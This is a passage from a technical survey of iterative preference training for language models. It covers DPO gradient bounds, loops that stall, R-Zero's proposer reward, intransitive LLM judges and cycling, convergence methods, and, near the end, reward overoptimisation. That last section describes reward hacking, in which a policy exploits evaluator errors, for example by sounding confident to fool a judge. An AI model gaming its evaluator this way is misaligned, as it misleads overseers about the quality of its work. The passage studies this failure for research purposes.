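$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The left-hand side is the size of the part of the DPO gradient that sets the update's direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that as the representations converge, the gradient vanishes and training collapses.

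The theorem doesn't establish this, because it gives only an upper bound, and the bound includes a factor $C$ that depends on the pair and the model. The proof shows that $C$ is finite for each pair, but not that it stays below a fixed value as training continues. If the distance between representations halves while $C$ doubles, the bound stays the same. The proof also treats answers as points in a continuous space, although real answers are sequences of discrete tokens.

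For example, suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical except for the last token, which is "12" in one and "13" in the other. At that position, the two gradients with respect to the model's output scores differ by $+1$ for one token and $-1$ for the other. These values don't depend on how similar the solutions are in meaning or on the probabilities the model assigns them. The theorem still holds for this pair, but only because $C$ can be large.

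An upper limit also doesn't imply that more distant answers produce a larger gradient, so the theorem doesn't explain why the new method works. A better explanation for a stall is that fewer prompts yield pairs, or that the pairs have random labels and their gradients cancel when averaged. Developers could check this by measuring both the average gradient over many pairs and the size of the gradient on each pair. If the individual gradients stayed large while the average shrank, contradictory labels would be a likely cause.

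### Loops that slow down after two or three rounds

Researchers noticed loops slowing down before anyone measured the gap. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced DICE, which uses DPO's implicit reward as the evaluator. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt, and DICE scores each one based on how much more probable it has become since the previous checkpoint, minus a length penalty. DICE worked best when half of each round's training data came from the original preference dataset.

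The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of a Llama 3 8B model rose from 18.2% to 25.1% in the first round and to 27.6% in the second. The win rate of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues report no further improvement after three rounds.

Chen and colleagues suspected that coarse scoring was limiting a rival method, in which the policy graded its own answers from 0 to 5. With that method, Zephyr's adjusted win rate reached 15.4% in the first round and then fell to 14.1%. DICE also stopped improving, but ties can't be the reason, because its scores vary continuously and almost never tie exactly. Noise in the scores might explain it instead. On 500 pairs of answers from the first round of the Zephyr experiment, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time. This agreement would probably fall if later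 answers were closer in quality, but Chen and colleagues don't report it for later rounds.

In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied mathematics and programming problems without human-written answer keys. For mathematics, they first used GPT-4o's answers as the key. In later rounds, the policy solved each problem several times, and its most common answer became the key. Solutions that matched the key were labeled as chosen and the rest as rejected.

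Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, trained on the same 300,000 problems in every self-labelled round. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 66.7% to 67.8% and then 68.6%, before falling to 68.2% in the third round. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance on a test of 5,000 problems, but the gains had clearly slowed. A stall at the third round is not inevitable, since Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on new problems in each round, continued to improve for five self-labelled rounds, from 55.0% to 57.8%.

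Jiao and colleagues blame the plateau partly on a shortage of moderately difficult problems. As the policy improves, more of the training problems produce only correct solutions, while the hardest still produce none. Neither kind yields a valid preference pair. This is disengagement at the level of individual problems, even though nothing has selected the problems for difficulty.

The quality of the answer keys may matter too. In the programming experiments, the policy had to supply the expected outputs of test cases. Of these cases, 62.7% were correct in the first self-labelled round and 66.8% in both the second and third. If the keys stop improving, the policy may have nothing more to learn from them, even when its solutions still differ.

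The comparison between repeated and new problems is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two models also used different datasets. Mathstral's developers had already trained it on the dataset that supplied Llama's new problems, and Jiao and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried that dataset on Mathstral. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model, one on new problems and the other on repeated problems from the same source, and record how many problems yielded pairs in each round. New problems of the same average difficulty would help if the policy had memorised the old ones, but would not help much if the whole source had become too easy for it.

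Evidence from 2026 also suggests diminishing returns, though not from a single cause. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports gains mostly in the early rounds, and *TPMM-DPO* reports that ordinary iterative DPO got worse in the third round. Running out of usable pairs should only stall training, so that decline suggests another problem, such as noisy pairs or overfitting to the evaluator. These results can't establish disengagement without a count of usable pairs and a check on how often their labels are correct.

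### A proposer that aims for half

One way to keep problems at the right difficulty is to train a model to write them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *R-Zero*, where the proposer and the solver start as copies of the same base model. The solver attempts each of the proposer's mathematics problems several times. The solver's most common answer serves as the key, and $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that match it. The main part of the proposer's reward is

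$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

This is highest when half the attempts match the key and falls linearly to zero on either side. A separate penalty discourages near-duplicate problems. After training the proposer with reinforcement learning, the researchers have it write new problems, keep those with $\hat p$ in a band around one half, and train the solver on them. The cycle repeats with the improved solver.

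The reward is closely related to reduced virulence. If each failed attempt counts as a win for the problem, the problem's score is $1 - \hat p$. If the solver also fails every attempt at the hardest problem in the batch, normalising the scores changes nothing, and null virulence gives a fitness of $4\hat p(1-\hat p)$. This is proportional to the chance that two random attempts get different results.

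| Share of attempts solved | R-Zero reward | Null virulence | Moderate virulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's curve has a sharp peak at one half, while null virulence has a rounded one. Both rank problems in the same order, so they would have had the same effect in Cartlidge's experiments, where tournaments used only the ranking. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward also matters, so R-Zero's proposer has a stronger incentive to move from 0.6 to 0.5 than it would have with the rounded curve. Moderate virulence would be a poor choice for this loop because it rewards an impossible problem almost as much as the best one.

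R-Zero's reward also has an advantage over reduced virulence because it doesn't depend on the best score in the current batch. A problem that the solver always fails gets no reward, even if every other problem is equally hard. If all the proposer's problems are impossible for the solver, they all get the same reward, so there are no differences in reward to train on, as in Cartlidge's disengaged populations. But as soon as the proposer writes one that the solver sometimes gets right, that problem gets a higher reward than the rest.

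The weakness is that $\hat p$ measures agreement rather than correctness. If a solver keeps giving the same wrong answer, $\hat p$ is close to 1, so the proposer gets little reward for a problem that exposes the error. An ambiguous problem with two defensible answers can have a $\hat p$ of one half and earn the maximum reward, even though it teaches the solver nothing useful. Hillis's parasites avoided this problem because a program could check whether a network had sorted a list. With a similar checker, the same reward would favour problems that the solver gets right about half the time.

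## Intransitive preferences and cycling

A preference loop can also fail to make progress while its comparisons are still informative. If the evaluator's preferences are intransitive, or circular, the policy can beat its latest opponent in every round and still return to earlier answers.

Intransitivity is a property of the comparisons, while cycling is a behaviour of the search. You could establish intransitivity by judging three fixed answers, without training anything. Watson and Pollack describe the usual hypothesis that intransitive contests make a population cycle, and note that it is often hard to confirm when a particular system fails. The hypothesis is plausible, but intransitivity and cycling can each occur without the other.

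### Circular wins without cycling

In Watson and Pollack's intransitive numbers game, each candidate is a point $(x,y)$, and improving means raising both coordinates. The game compares two points on the coordinate where their values are closer, and the larger value wins. Three points are enough to make a circle:

- $(0,0)$ beats $(-1,2)$. They differ by 1 on $x$ and by 2 on $y$, so $x$ decides.
- $(-1,2)$ beats $(2,1)$, because they are closer on $y$.
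- $(2,1)$ beats $(0,0)$, again on $y$.

Funes and Pujals analysed how the simplest coevolutionary algorithm behaves in this game. The algorithm starts from one point, makes a small random change, and keeps the new point if it beats the old one. They proved that its long-run direction is the average of all the changes that win. Half of all possible changes win, and some of those lower one coordinate considerably. But if the changes are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, the average winning change raises each coordinate by about 0.12. Both coordinates therefore rise steadily over the long run, and the algorithm's chance of losing to any given ancestor approaches zero.

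This works only because the winning changes don't cancel out. In a perfectly balanced game they cancel out, and the point wanders at random. Funes and Pujals only sketch proofs, for games with three symmetrical regions, that neither larger populations nor accepting a new point only if it beats the last several would help. In what they call a deceiving game, the average winning change points towards a losing region. Each new point beats the one before but becomes almost certain to lose to its distant ancestors. Choosing the winner of a tournament among many mutants fixes that case.

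Funes and Pujals consider perfect balance extremely unlikely among all possible games. By analogy, a judge that mostly follows a consistent ranking should still improve a policy, even if it occasionally contradicts that ranking.

### Cycling without circular wins

Watson and Pollack also found that oscillation can occur without intransitivity, when candidates have several dimensions and their measured performance differs from their true performance. Suppose a policy's answers score 60 for accuracy and 40 for brevity. One round rewards only brevity, so accuracy falls to 40 and brevity rises to 60. The next round rewards only accuracy, and both scores return to their original values. The policy oscillates even though each round's test ranks all answers consistently.

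Coevolution researchers call this a focusing problem, because selection concentrates on one dimension and neglects the rest. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack (2003) argue that focusing deserves at least as much attention as circular wins. They prove that a large class of coevolutionary problems fits into an ordered space with $n$ dimensions, where candidates are points and larger coordinates are better. Results from the numbers game should therefore apply more widely than its simplicity suggests.

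Rock-paper-scissors shows how circular wins can fit into an ordered space. Each move can be described by its results against rock, paper and scissors, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Rock gets $(0.5, 0, 1)$, paper gets $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and scissors gets $(0, 1, 0.5)$. No move is at least as good as another on every coordinate, so no move ranks above another when all the coordinates are considered together. The search's next step depends on which coordinates it rewards.

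In Bucci and Pollack's experiments with the numbers game, focusing in transitive games could cause more trouble than intransitivity. A consistent judge therefore doesn't rule out cycling in a preference loop, particularly if the mix of problem types changes between rounds.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The policy gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. The expected win rate of C against this policy is

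$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

The same calculation gives 0.54 for A and 0.40 for B. The rarest answer has the highest win rate because it beats the most common one, so its share grows fastest in relative terms. The policy's average win rate against itself is 0.5.

We now apply the ideal self-play update repeatedly with $\eta = 5$. Each update multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{5w}$, where $w$ is the answer's current win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The last column shows which single answer does best against the policy.

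| Updates | A | B | C | Best reply and its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | C, 56% |
| 1 | 69.8% | 17.3% | 12.9% | C, 60% |
| 2 | 69.8% | 9.4% | 20.8% | C, 62% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 4.0% | 56.2% | C, 57% |
| 6 | 10.2% | 6.8% | 83.0% | B, 65% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 49.2% | 49.5% | B, 60% |
| 12 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 5.2% | A, 67% |
| 16 | 59.7% | 40.0% | 0.3% | A, 58% |

The lead passes from A to C to B and back to A. Each policy beats the one before it, starting with a win of 51.8% to 48.2%. But the policy after 16 updates beats the original only 48.4% of the time.

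The policy also doesn't return exactly to where it started, since C has fallen from 10% to 0.3%. This outward drift is a general feature of the update. The three win rates always average one half, so the product of the three probabilities changes by

$$\log(\pi_A\pi_B\pi_C)_{t+1} - \log(\pi_A\pi_B\pi_C)_t = -3\log\sum_i \pi_t(i)\,e^{5(w_i - 1/2)} \;\le\; 0$$

The sum is never below 1, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average here is zero. The product is largest when all three probabilities are one third, so as it shrinks, the policy keeps moving away from that balanced mix. With infinitely small steps, the policy would follow a closed loop instead.

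The balanced mix is the Nash equilibrium of this game, since every answer wins exactly half the time against it. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that whenever no answer wins a majority against every alternative, the equilibrium has to mix several answers.

### Consistent people, circular groups

Circular preferences don't require anyone to be confused. The Marquis de Condorcet described how they arise in voting in 1785. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

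- The first prefers A to B to C.
- The second prefers B to C to A.
- The third prefers C to A to B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The example from Munos and colleagues, with three types of people, has the same structure. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) cites evidence from the 1950s that pooled human preferences can be intransitive even where individual preferences may not be.

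Pooling consistent rankings can produce only moderately strong circles. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The three majorities therefore can't add up to more than 200%, so if they are equal, each is at most 67%. The three 70% majorities in the worked example add up to 210%, so at least a tenth of the individual judgements behind them would have to be circular.

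The same arithmetic applies to a single judge that weighs several criteria. If ranking the answers by accuracy, by clarity and by tone gave the same three orders as the three people above, a judge that preferred whichever answer was better on at least two criteria would have circular preferences. A reward model that gives each answer one number would hide this disagreement among the criteria, while a pairwise judge could pass it on to the policy.

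### How often language-model judges are intransitive

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) measured intransitive preferences on AlpacaEval's instructions, using answers from 20 models. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs. It saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. As judges, GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and 8.5% when they were close, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap, near the 25% that coin flips would produce.

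Much of this came from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, position changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. Some intransitivity remained in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts even when position made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made intransitivity more common, and so did allowing ties.

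Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, asking about each pair three times. When the criterion was coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, but across all criteria, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circular triple. The share of documents is much higher because eight summaries make 56 triples, and a document counts if any one of them is circular. In the worst document, 30% of triples were circular. Reordering the summaries to remove the circular triples didn't improve agreement with human rankings, so most of them were probably noise.

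Higher figures often depend on how researchers count ties. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a group linked by cycles or ties. If A beats B, B beats C, and the verdict between A and C changes with the order in which they are shown, all three answers count. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a violation rate of 15.2% for Llama 3.1 70B on sets of several answers, mostly because of contradictory ties. Breaking ties with the judge's own probabilities, or with how predictable the text was to the judge, cut the rate to 4.4%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 85% to 90% of violations come from ties.

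Two other papers show how much the measured rate of intransitivity depends on the judge and the procedure. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) excludes every comparison whose verdict depends on order. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples are circular, and half of the conditions have none. The exclusion also discards most of the triples in the worst conditions, and probably the closest ones.

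| Study | Judge | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instruction with intransitive verdicts on three models | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 21–23% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four judges | Circular triple, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | Circular preferences among three answers | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
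| Wang and colleagues, *TrustJudge* | Llama 3.1 70B | Set of answers with a circle or contradictory ties | 15.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answer in a group linked by circles or ties | 68% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | Several conditions | Circular triple, order-dependent verdicts excluded | 0–1.7% |

#### Noise or a stable circle?

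A circle in the judge's preferences matters for a preference loop only if it persists when the judge repeats its comparisons. If the judge picks at random between three equally good answers, comparing each pair once, a quarter of such triples will look circular. But every expected win rate is one half, so nothing pushes the policy round in a circle.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate these two properties. For consistency within one run, they use a coefficient that Kendall and Smith introduced,

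$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T$ is the number of circular triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. For stability, they measure how well the rankings from separate runs agree. A judge that made up a random ranking for each run and stuck to it would score a perfect 1 for consistency, but its rankings would be useless. Another judge could give the same circular verdicts every time. Only the second would give a loop a persistent reason to cycle.

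In practice, too, no model was best on both properties. Pokharel and colleagues asked three models to prioritise people for housing support and emergency care. Llama's verdicts were the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

Averaging over prompts removes most cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no cycle among the 20 models, only smaller departures from a single scale of quality. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Individual prompts could still have stable cycles, since cycles in different directions can cancel out in the average.

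Preference cycles are most common among answers of similar quality, and answers sampled from one policy are often similar in quality. Scoring each answer separately avoids most cycles. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), methods that did this had negligible intransitivity compared with pairwise ranking. But the scores can still be wrong, and focusing can still make the training loop oscillate.

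### Methods that settle

Researchers have several ways to stop a policy from circling, and they differ in which policy ends up near the equilibrium.

#### Averaging over rounds

Even when individual policies cycle, their average can approach the equilibrium. In the worked example, the average of the first 16 policies assigns 25% to A, 41% to B and 34% to C. The best reply wins 51.7% of the time against this mixture, compared with 67% against the policy after 12 updates.

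SPPO's guarantee covers the average policy across its checkpoints, which comes within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. It doesn't cover the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each answer. Zhou and colleagues consider this impractical for large models.

#### A penalty towards a fixed policy

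The KL penalty in Nash learning changes the game so that the last checkpoint can settle. The penalised equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

The penalised equilibrium generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game. If the reference policy in the worked example is the starting policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalised equilibrium is roughly 58% A, 17% B and 25% C. A policy that always answered C would beat it 58% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, the best reply would win only about 51% of the time, but a weaker penalty makes convergence slower.

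The reference has to stay fixed. In SPPO it moves with each checkpoint, which is why the worked example can keep drifting.

#### Extragradient steps

An ordinary update responds to the current policy, which will have changed by the time the update is complete. Extragradient methods look one step ahead:

1. Update the current policy as usual to get a trial policy.
2. Measure each answer's win rate against the trial policy.
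3. Go back to the current policy and update it using those win rates.

In the worked example, the trial policy is the result of the first update and produces A 69.8% of the time. A's win rate against it is only 50.9%, down from 54%, while C's rises to 60.5%. The real update uses these win rates and gives 64.9% A, 17.6% B and 17.5% C. Looking ahead therefore makes the policy drift inward, raising the product of the probabilities from 0.0180 to 0.0200, whereas the ordinary update would make it drift outward and lower the product to 0.0156.

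Zhou and colleagues combine this step with a KL penalty in EGPO. They prove that each update multiplies the last policy's distance from the penalised equilibrium by about $1-\eta\beta$. If $\eta\beta = 0.01$, the distance halves about every 69 updates. With a suitably weak penalty, the last policy can get within $\varepsilon$ of the original equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon$ updates. Random noise in the win rates leaves a permanent error but doesn't slow convergence.

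Optimistic multiplicative weights saves work by using the previous update's win rates to predict the next ones. Chen and colleagues prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence* that its last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game without a regularization penalty. In their test on a game with perfectly circular preferences, the policy started close to always giving one answer, oscillated at first, and then settled steadily.

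Their proof requires an equilibrium in which every possible answer has nonzero probability. Rock-paper-scissors has one, but the set of all text a language model could write does not, because an answer that loses to every other can't be part of an equilibrium. The result is therefore most relevant to a small set of competitive answers. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of such methods, even with two actions.

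#### A stable reference opponent

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) presents the Marker Gene Method, which keeps one past opponent, the marker, as a reference. By default, 90% of a candidate's score comes from its results against the marker and 10% from its results against a sample of current opponents. If a candidate beats the marker but does poorly against the sample, the marker's weight falls towards 50%.

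The marker changes only after most scores in the top quarter of the population have stayed above a threshold for several generations. Its replacement must also have survived several generations. Unlike a hall of fame, the method doesn't dilute new opponents with a growing history of old ones.

Shi and colleagues tested the Marker Gene Method on rock-paper-scissors with two populations of 100 candidates, each a set of probabilities for the three moves. Populations with no remedy or with a hall of fame kept cycling, while populations using the Marker Gene Method settled near one third for each move. A gradient-based method got closer to equilibrium than the Marker Gene Method in the three-move game, as did a method that builds up a set of strategies in a version with 1,000 moves. The Marker Gene Method did best in a version with 100 moves.

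The method's theoretical guarantee applies only to populations already near equilibrium. In symmetric zero-sum games, such a population returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, and if scoring noise is small, it is expected to stay nearby for a very long time. The tests used simple games and a simulated resource problem, so they don't show how well the method would work with language models.

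| Method | Which policy settles | Where it settles | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average of all checkpoints | Original equilibrium | Exact updates |
| Nash learning | Last checkpoint | Near the penalised equilibrium, within an error that depends on step size | Fixed reference policy |
| EGPO | Last checkpoint | Penalised equilibrium, or close to the original one with a weak penalty | Small steps; noise leaves some error |
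| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last checkpoint | Original equilibrium | An equilibrium that includes every answer; small steps |
| Marker Gene Method | Population | Original equilibrium | Symmetric, strictly competitive game; start near equilibrium |

The guarantees for preference training all assume that the judge's preferences stay fixed. They also assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of neural networks. Zhou and colleagues designed EGPO to need only one gradient step per update, because methods that solve a whole optimisation problem in each round accumulate errors when training stops early. This narrows the gap between theory and practice but doesn't remove it.

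### Has anyone seen a preference loop cycle?

Published experiments show that cycling is possible in a preference loop, but there seems to be no clear case of it in a trained language model. Nolfi and Floreano's simulated prey abandoned and rediscovered an escape strategy, so cycling isn't confined to abstract games.

One reason may be that preference loops are too short. For small circles around the balanced mix, one full cycle takes about

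$$\frac{2\pi\sqrt{3}}{\eta d} \approx \frac{10.9}{\eta d}$$

updates, where $d$ is how far each preference exceeds 50%. If each round reached its exact optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, then $\eta$ would be 10. A circle of 55% preferences would take about 22 rounds, and one of 70% preferences between five and six. Many published loops stop after three, and incomplete training would make each cycle longer still.

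Averages could also hide cycling. If only a few percent of prompts have stable circular preferences, and the policy is at a different point in the cycle on each, the overall win rate will barely move. To detect this, a developer would have to follow individual prompts and check whether a type of answer disappears and then returns.

Losing to an old checkpoint is weaker evidence of cycling, because the later policy would also have to resemble an earlier one. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang found a yeast lineage in which an evolved descendant outcompeted a recent ancestor but lost to a more distant one. That result is intransitive, but the yeast needn't have returned to an earlier form. Similarly, the drop in win rate that *TPMM-DPO* reports in the third round of iterative DPO could have many causes.

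A useful experiment would train two loops on the same prompts and answers for at least 20 rounds. One loop would use a judge with known circular preferences, and the other would use a Bradley-Terry judge fitted to the same comparisons. If earlier types of answer reappeared only in the first loop, circular preferences would be the likely cause. If they reappeared in both, focusing or changes in the training data would be a better explanation.

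### Can intransitivity preserve variety?

Some researchers see a benefit in circular preferences. Self-play without a fixed penalty eventually favours a single best answer if the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model. When the judge's preferences are circular, another answer can beat any that becomes too common, so the equilibrium keeps several answers. *Emerging Diversity in a Population of Evolving Intransitive Dice* (2022) reports a similar effect in a simulation where each competitor's genome is the set of numbers on a die. New species split off from existing ones while still in contact with them.

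Whether the variety survives depends on how the system changes over time. In ecological models, circular competition preserves species more reliably when individuals compete mainly with their neighbours. In smaller, well-mixed populations, growing swings in species' numbers can drive some extinct.

The worked example has the same problem. All three answers belong in the equilibrium, but after 16 updates C has a probability of only 0.3%. A loop that samples five answers per prompt would draw C for about 1 prompt in 70. Without averaging, a fixed penalty or a look-ahead step, the loop may lose C even though intransitivity makes it worth keeping.

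Whether the variety is worth keeping depends on what causes the preference cycle. If three groups of users want different things, an equilibrium mixture at least gives each group its preferred answer some of the time. If the cycle comes from position bias or contradictory ties, the mixture preserves answers for no good reason, and it would be better to fix the judge.

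## Overfitting a fixed evaluator

Training a policy against a judge can go wrong even if the judge's preferences are perfectly consistent. Any judge measures only part of what developers care about, and if it never changes, each round of training optimises the policy further for that part. Coevolution researchers call the result overspecialisation. Machine learning researchers have measured a similar problem, reward overoptimisation, more precisely.

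### Overspecialisation, overfitting and reward hacking

Cartlidge illustrates overspecialisation with two coevolving populations of tennis players. One population has slow reactions, so the other starts hitting the ball harder. Power keeps increasing while agility, accuracy and stamina, which current opponents don't test, decline. The resulting players win their usual matches but are poorly prepared to face an all-rounder.

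The scoring in this example is accurate, because hitting harder does beat those opponents and more matches against them would confirm it. Accurate scoring distinguishes overspecialisation from two failures that can look the same on a graph of scores. In statistical overfitting, a learner treats chance features of its training data as meaningful. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator, for example by sounding confident when the judge confuses confidence with correctness.

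| Failure | What goes wrong | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Overspecialisation | Accurate tests leave out abilities that matter | Test the missing abilities |
| Statistical overfitting | The training sample contains chance patterns | Use new examples of the same kind |
| Reward hacking | The evaluator gives bad answers high scores | Have a more careful evaluator rescore the same answers |

The three can occur together. A reward model that has overfitted to its training comparisons will overrate some answers. The policy can learn to write those answers, which may damage its other abilities.

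Whether something is overspecialised also depends on what somebody wants from it. Cartlidge argues that biologists can't call a species overspecialised unless its specialisation leads to extinction, because evolution has no goal for the species to fall short of. A model that translates well but can't do arithmetic is overspecialised only if its users need arithmetic.

### Focusing in the numbers game

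De Jong and Pollack studied this failure in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, using a variant of the numbers game called compare-on-one. Candidates and tests are lists of numbers, and the goal is to raise every number. Each test checks only the dimension where its own value is highest, and a candidate passes if its value there is at least as high as the test's. A single test therefore gives no information about the candidate's other dimensions.

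Suppose three tennis players are rated for power and accuracy: A has $(5,5)$, B has $(6,4)$ and C has $(7,2)$. The only tests are $(5.5,0)$ and $(6.5,0)$, which check only power. A passes neither, B passes one and C passes both, so selection favours C despite an accuracy of 2. De Jong and Pollack measured progress by each candidate's lowest value, which stops rising as soon as the search neglects any dimension and here falls from 5 for A to 2 for C.

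Focusing doesn't always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals analysed a related game in which a new point beats the old one if it is higher on either coordinate, so a change loses only if it lowers both. If the possible changes are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, the average winning change raises each coordinate by about 0.14, so even the simplest coevolutionary algorithm improves on both.

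Focusing does more damage when gains on one dimension usually come at the expense of another. In de Jong and Pollack's hardest reported game, which had five dimensions, 86% of the mutations that raised one value lowered another, typically by more. Several of the methods they tried got worse over time. A preference loop should therefore be most at risk when its evaluator omits something important and sacrificing it is the easiest way to raise the score.

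### When the tests stop changing

In coevolution, opponents may eventually expose an overspecialised population's weaknesses. The slow tennis players might evolve faster reactions, or learn to play soft, accurate shots that power hitters can't return.

If the opponents evolve more and more slowly until they stop, the process becomes ordinary evolution by Cartlidge's definition. Fixed opponents can't drive a cycle, but they will also never develop a shot that punishes poor accuracy. Performance against them becomes a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants, and the search maximises it. A hall of fame approaches the same limit as it grows.

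A DPO loop with a frozen reward model starts at this limit, and extra rounds increase the pressure on the proxy. In the ideal case, $T$ rounds multiply each answer's probability by $e^{Tr/\beta}$ before rescaling. Suppose the rewards of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Then the average reward rises by $Ts^2/\beta$, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is

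$$K = \frac{T^2 s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gain in proxy reward} = s\sqrt{2K}$$

The policy's KL divergence from its starting point, $K$, rises with the square of the number of rounds, so it is nine times as large after three rounds as after one. The proxy reward rises with the square root of $K$.

### Reward overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Like Wolf and colleagues later, they trained policies against proxy reward models and measured quality with a gold reward model. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that gold reward first rises in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ and then declines.

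Suppose one ideal round produces a KL divergence of $K = 25$ nats, the proxy reward rises by $\sqrt{K}$, and the gold reward changes by $\sqrt{K} - 0.05K$. The coefficients are invented, but Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Their curve for reinforcement learning declines more gradually.

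| Rounds | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 225 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 400 | 20 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks after two rounds. After two more, the gain in proxy reward has doubled, but the gold reward has lost all of its gain. A developer who can see only the proxy reward has no reason to stop after the second round.

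Random errors in the proxy aren't enough to explain a steep decline. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality, however hard the policy optimises. If a few errors are extremely large, the highest-scoring answers will mostly owe their scores to error, and their average quality will fall back towards the starting level. For quality to fall below that level, the features that raise the score must make answers worse, which is the same kind of trade-off that makes focusing harmful.

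Later work has found overoptimisation beyond the original setting. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in DPO-type training. The implicit reward in these methods comes from a limited set of comparisons, which may be a poor guide to answers unlike those in the set. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation can begin before training has finished its first pass over the data, so stopping after one pass does not guarantee avoiding it.

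The survey also reports overoptimisation when developers use a reward model only to select among finished answers. It proposes that strong optimisation pushes a policy into the evaluator's "null space", the differences between answers that don't affect the score. This closely resembles focusing, but the null space can't fully explain overoptimisation, because optimisation favours a change that leaves the score the same only if it comes with something that raises the score.

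Researchers are also changing what they try to predict. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation had a cleaner relationship with the size of the reward model than with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* criticises earlier work for taking the proxy as given, without asking how much KL divergence its training data can support. The question is useful for preference loops because each round uses up some of that divergence. Retraining the reward model, as Wolf and colleagues did, can raise the limit.

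### Length growth in iterative DPO

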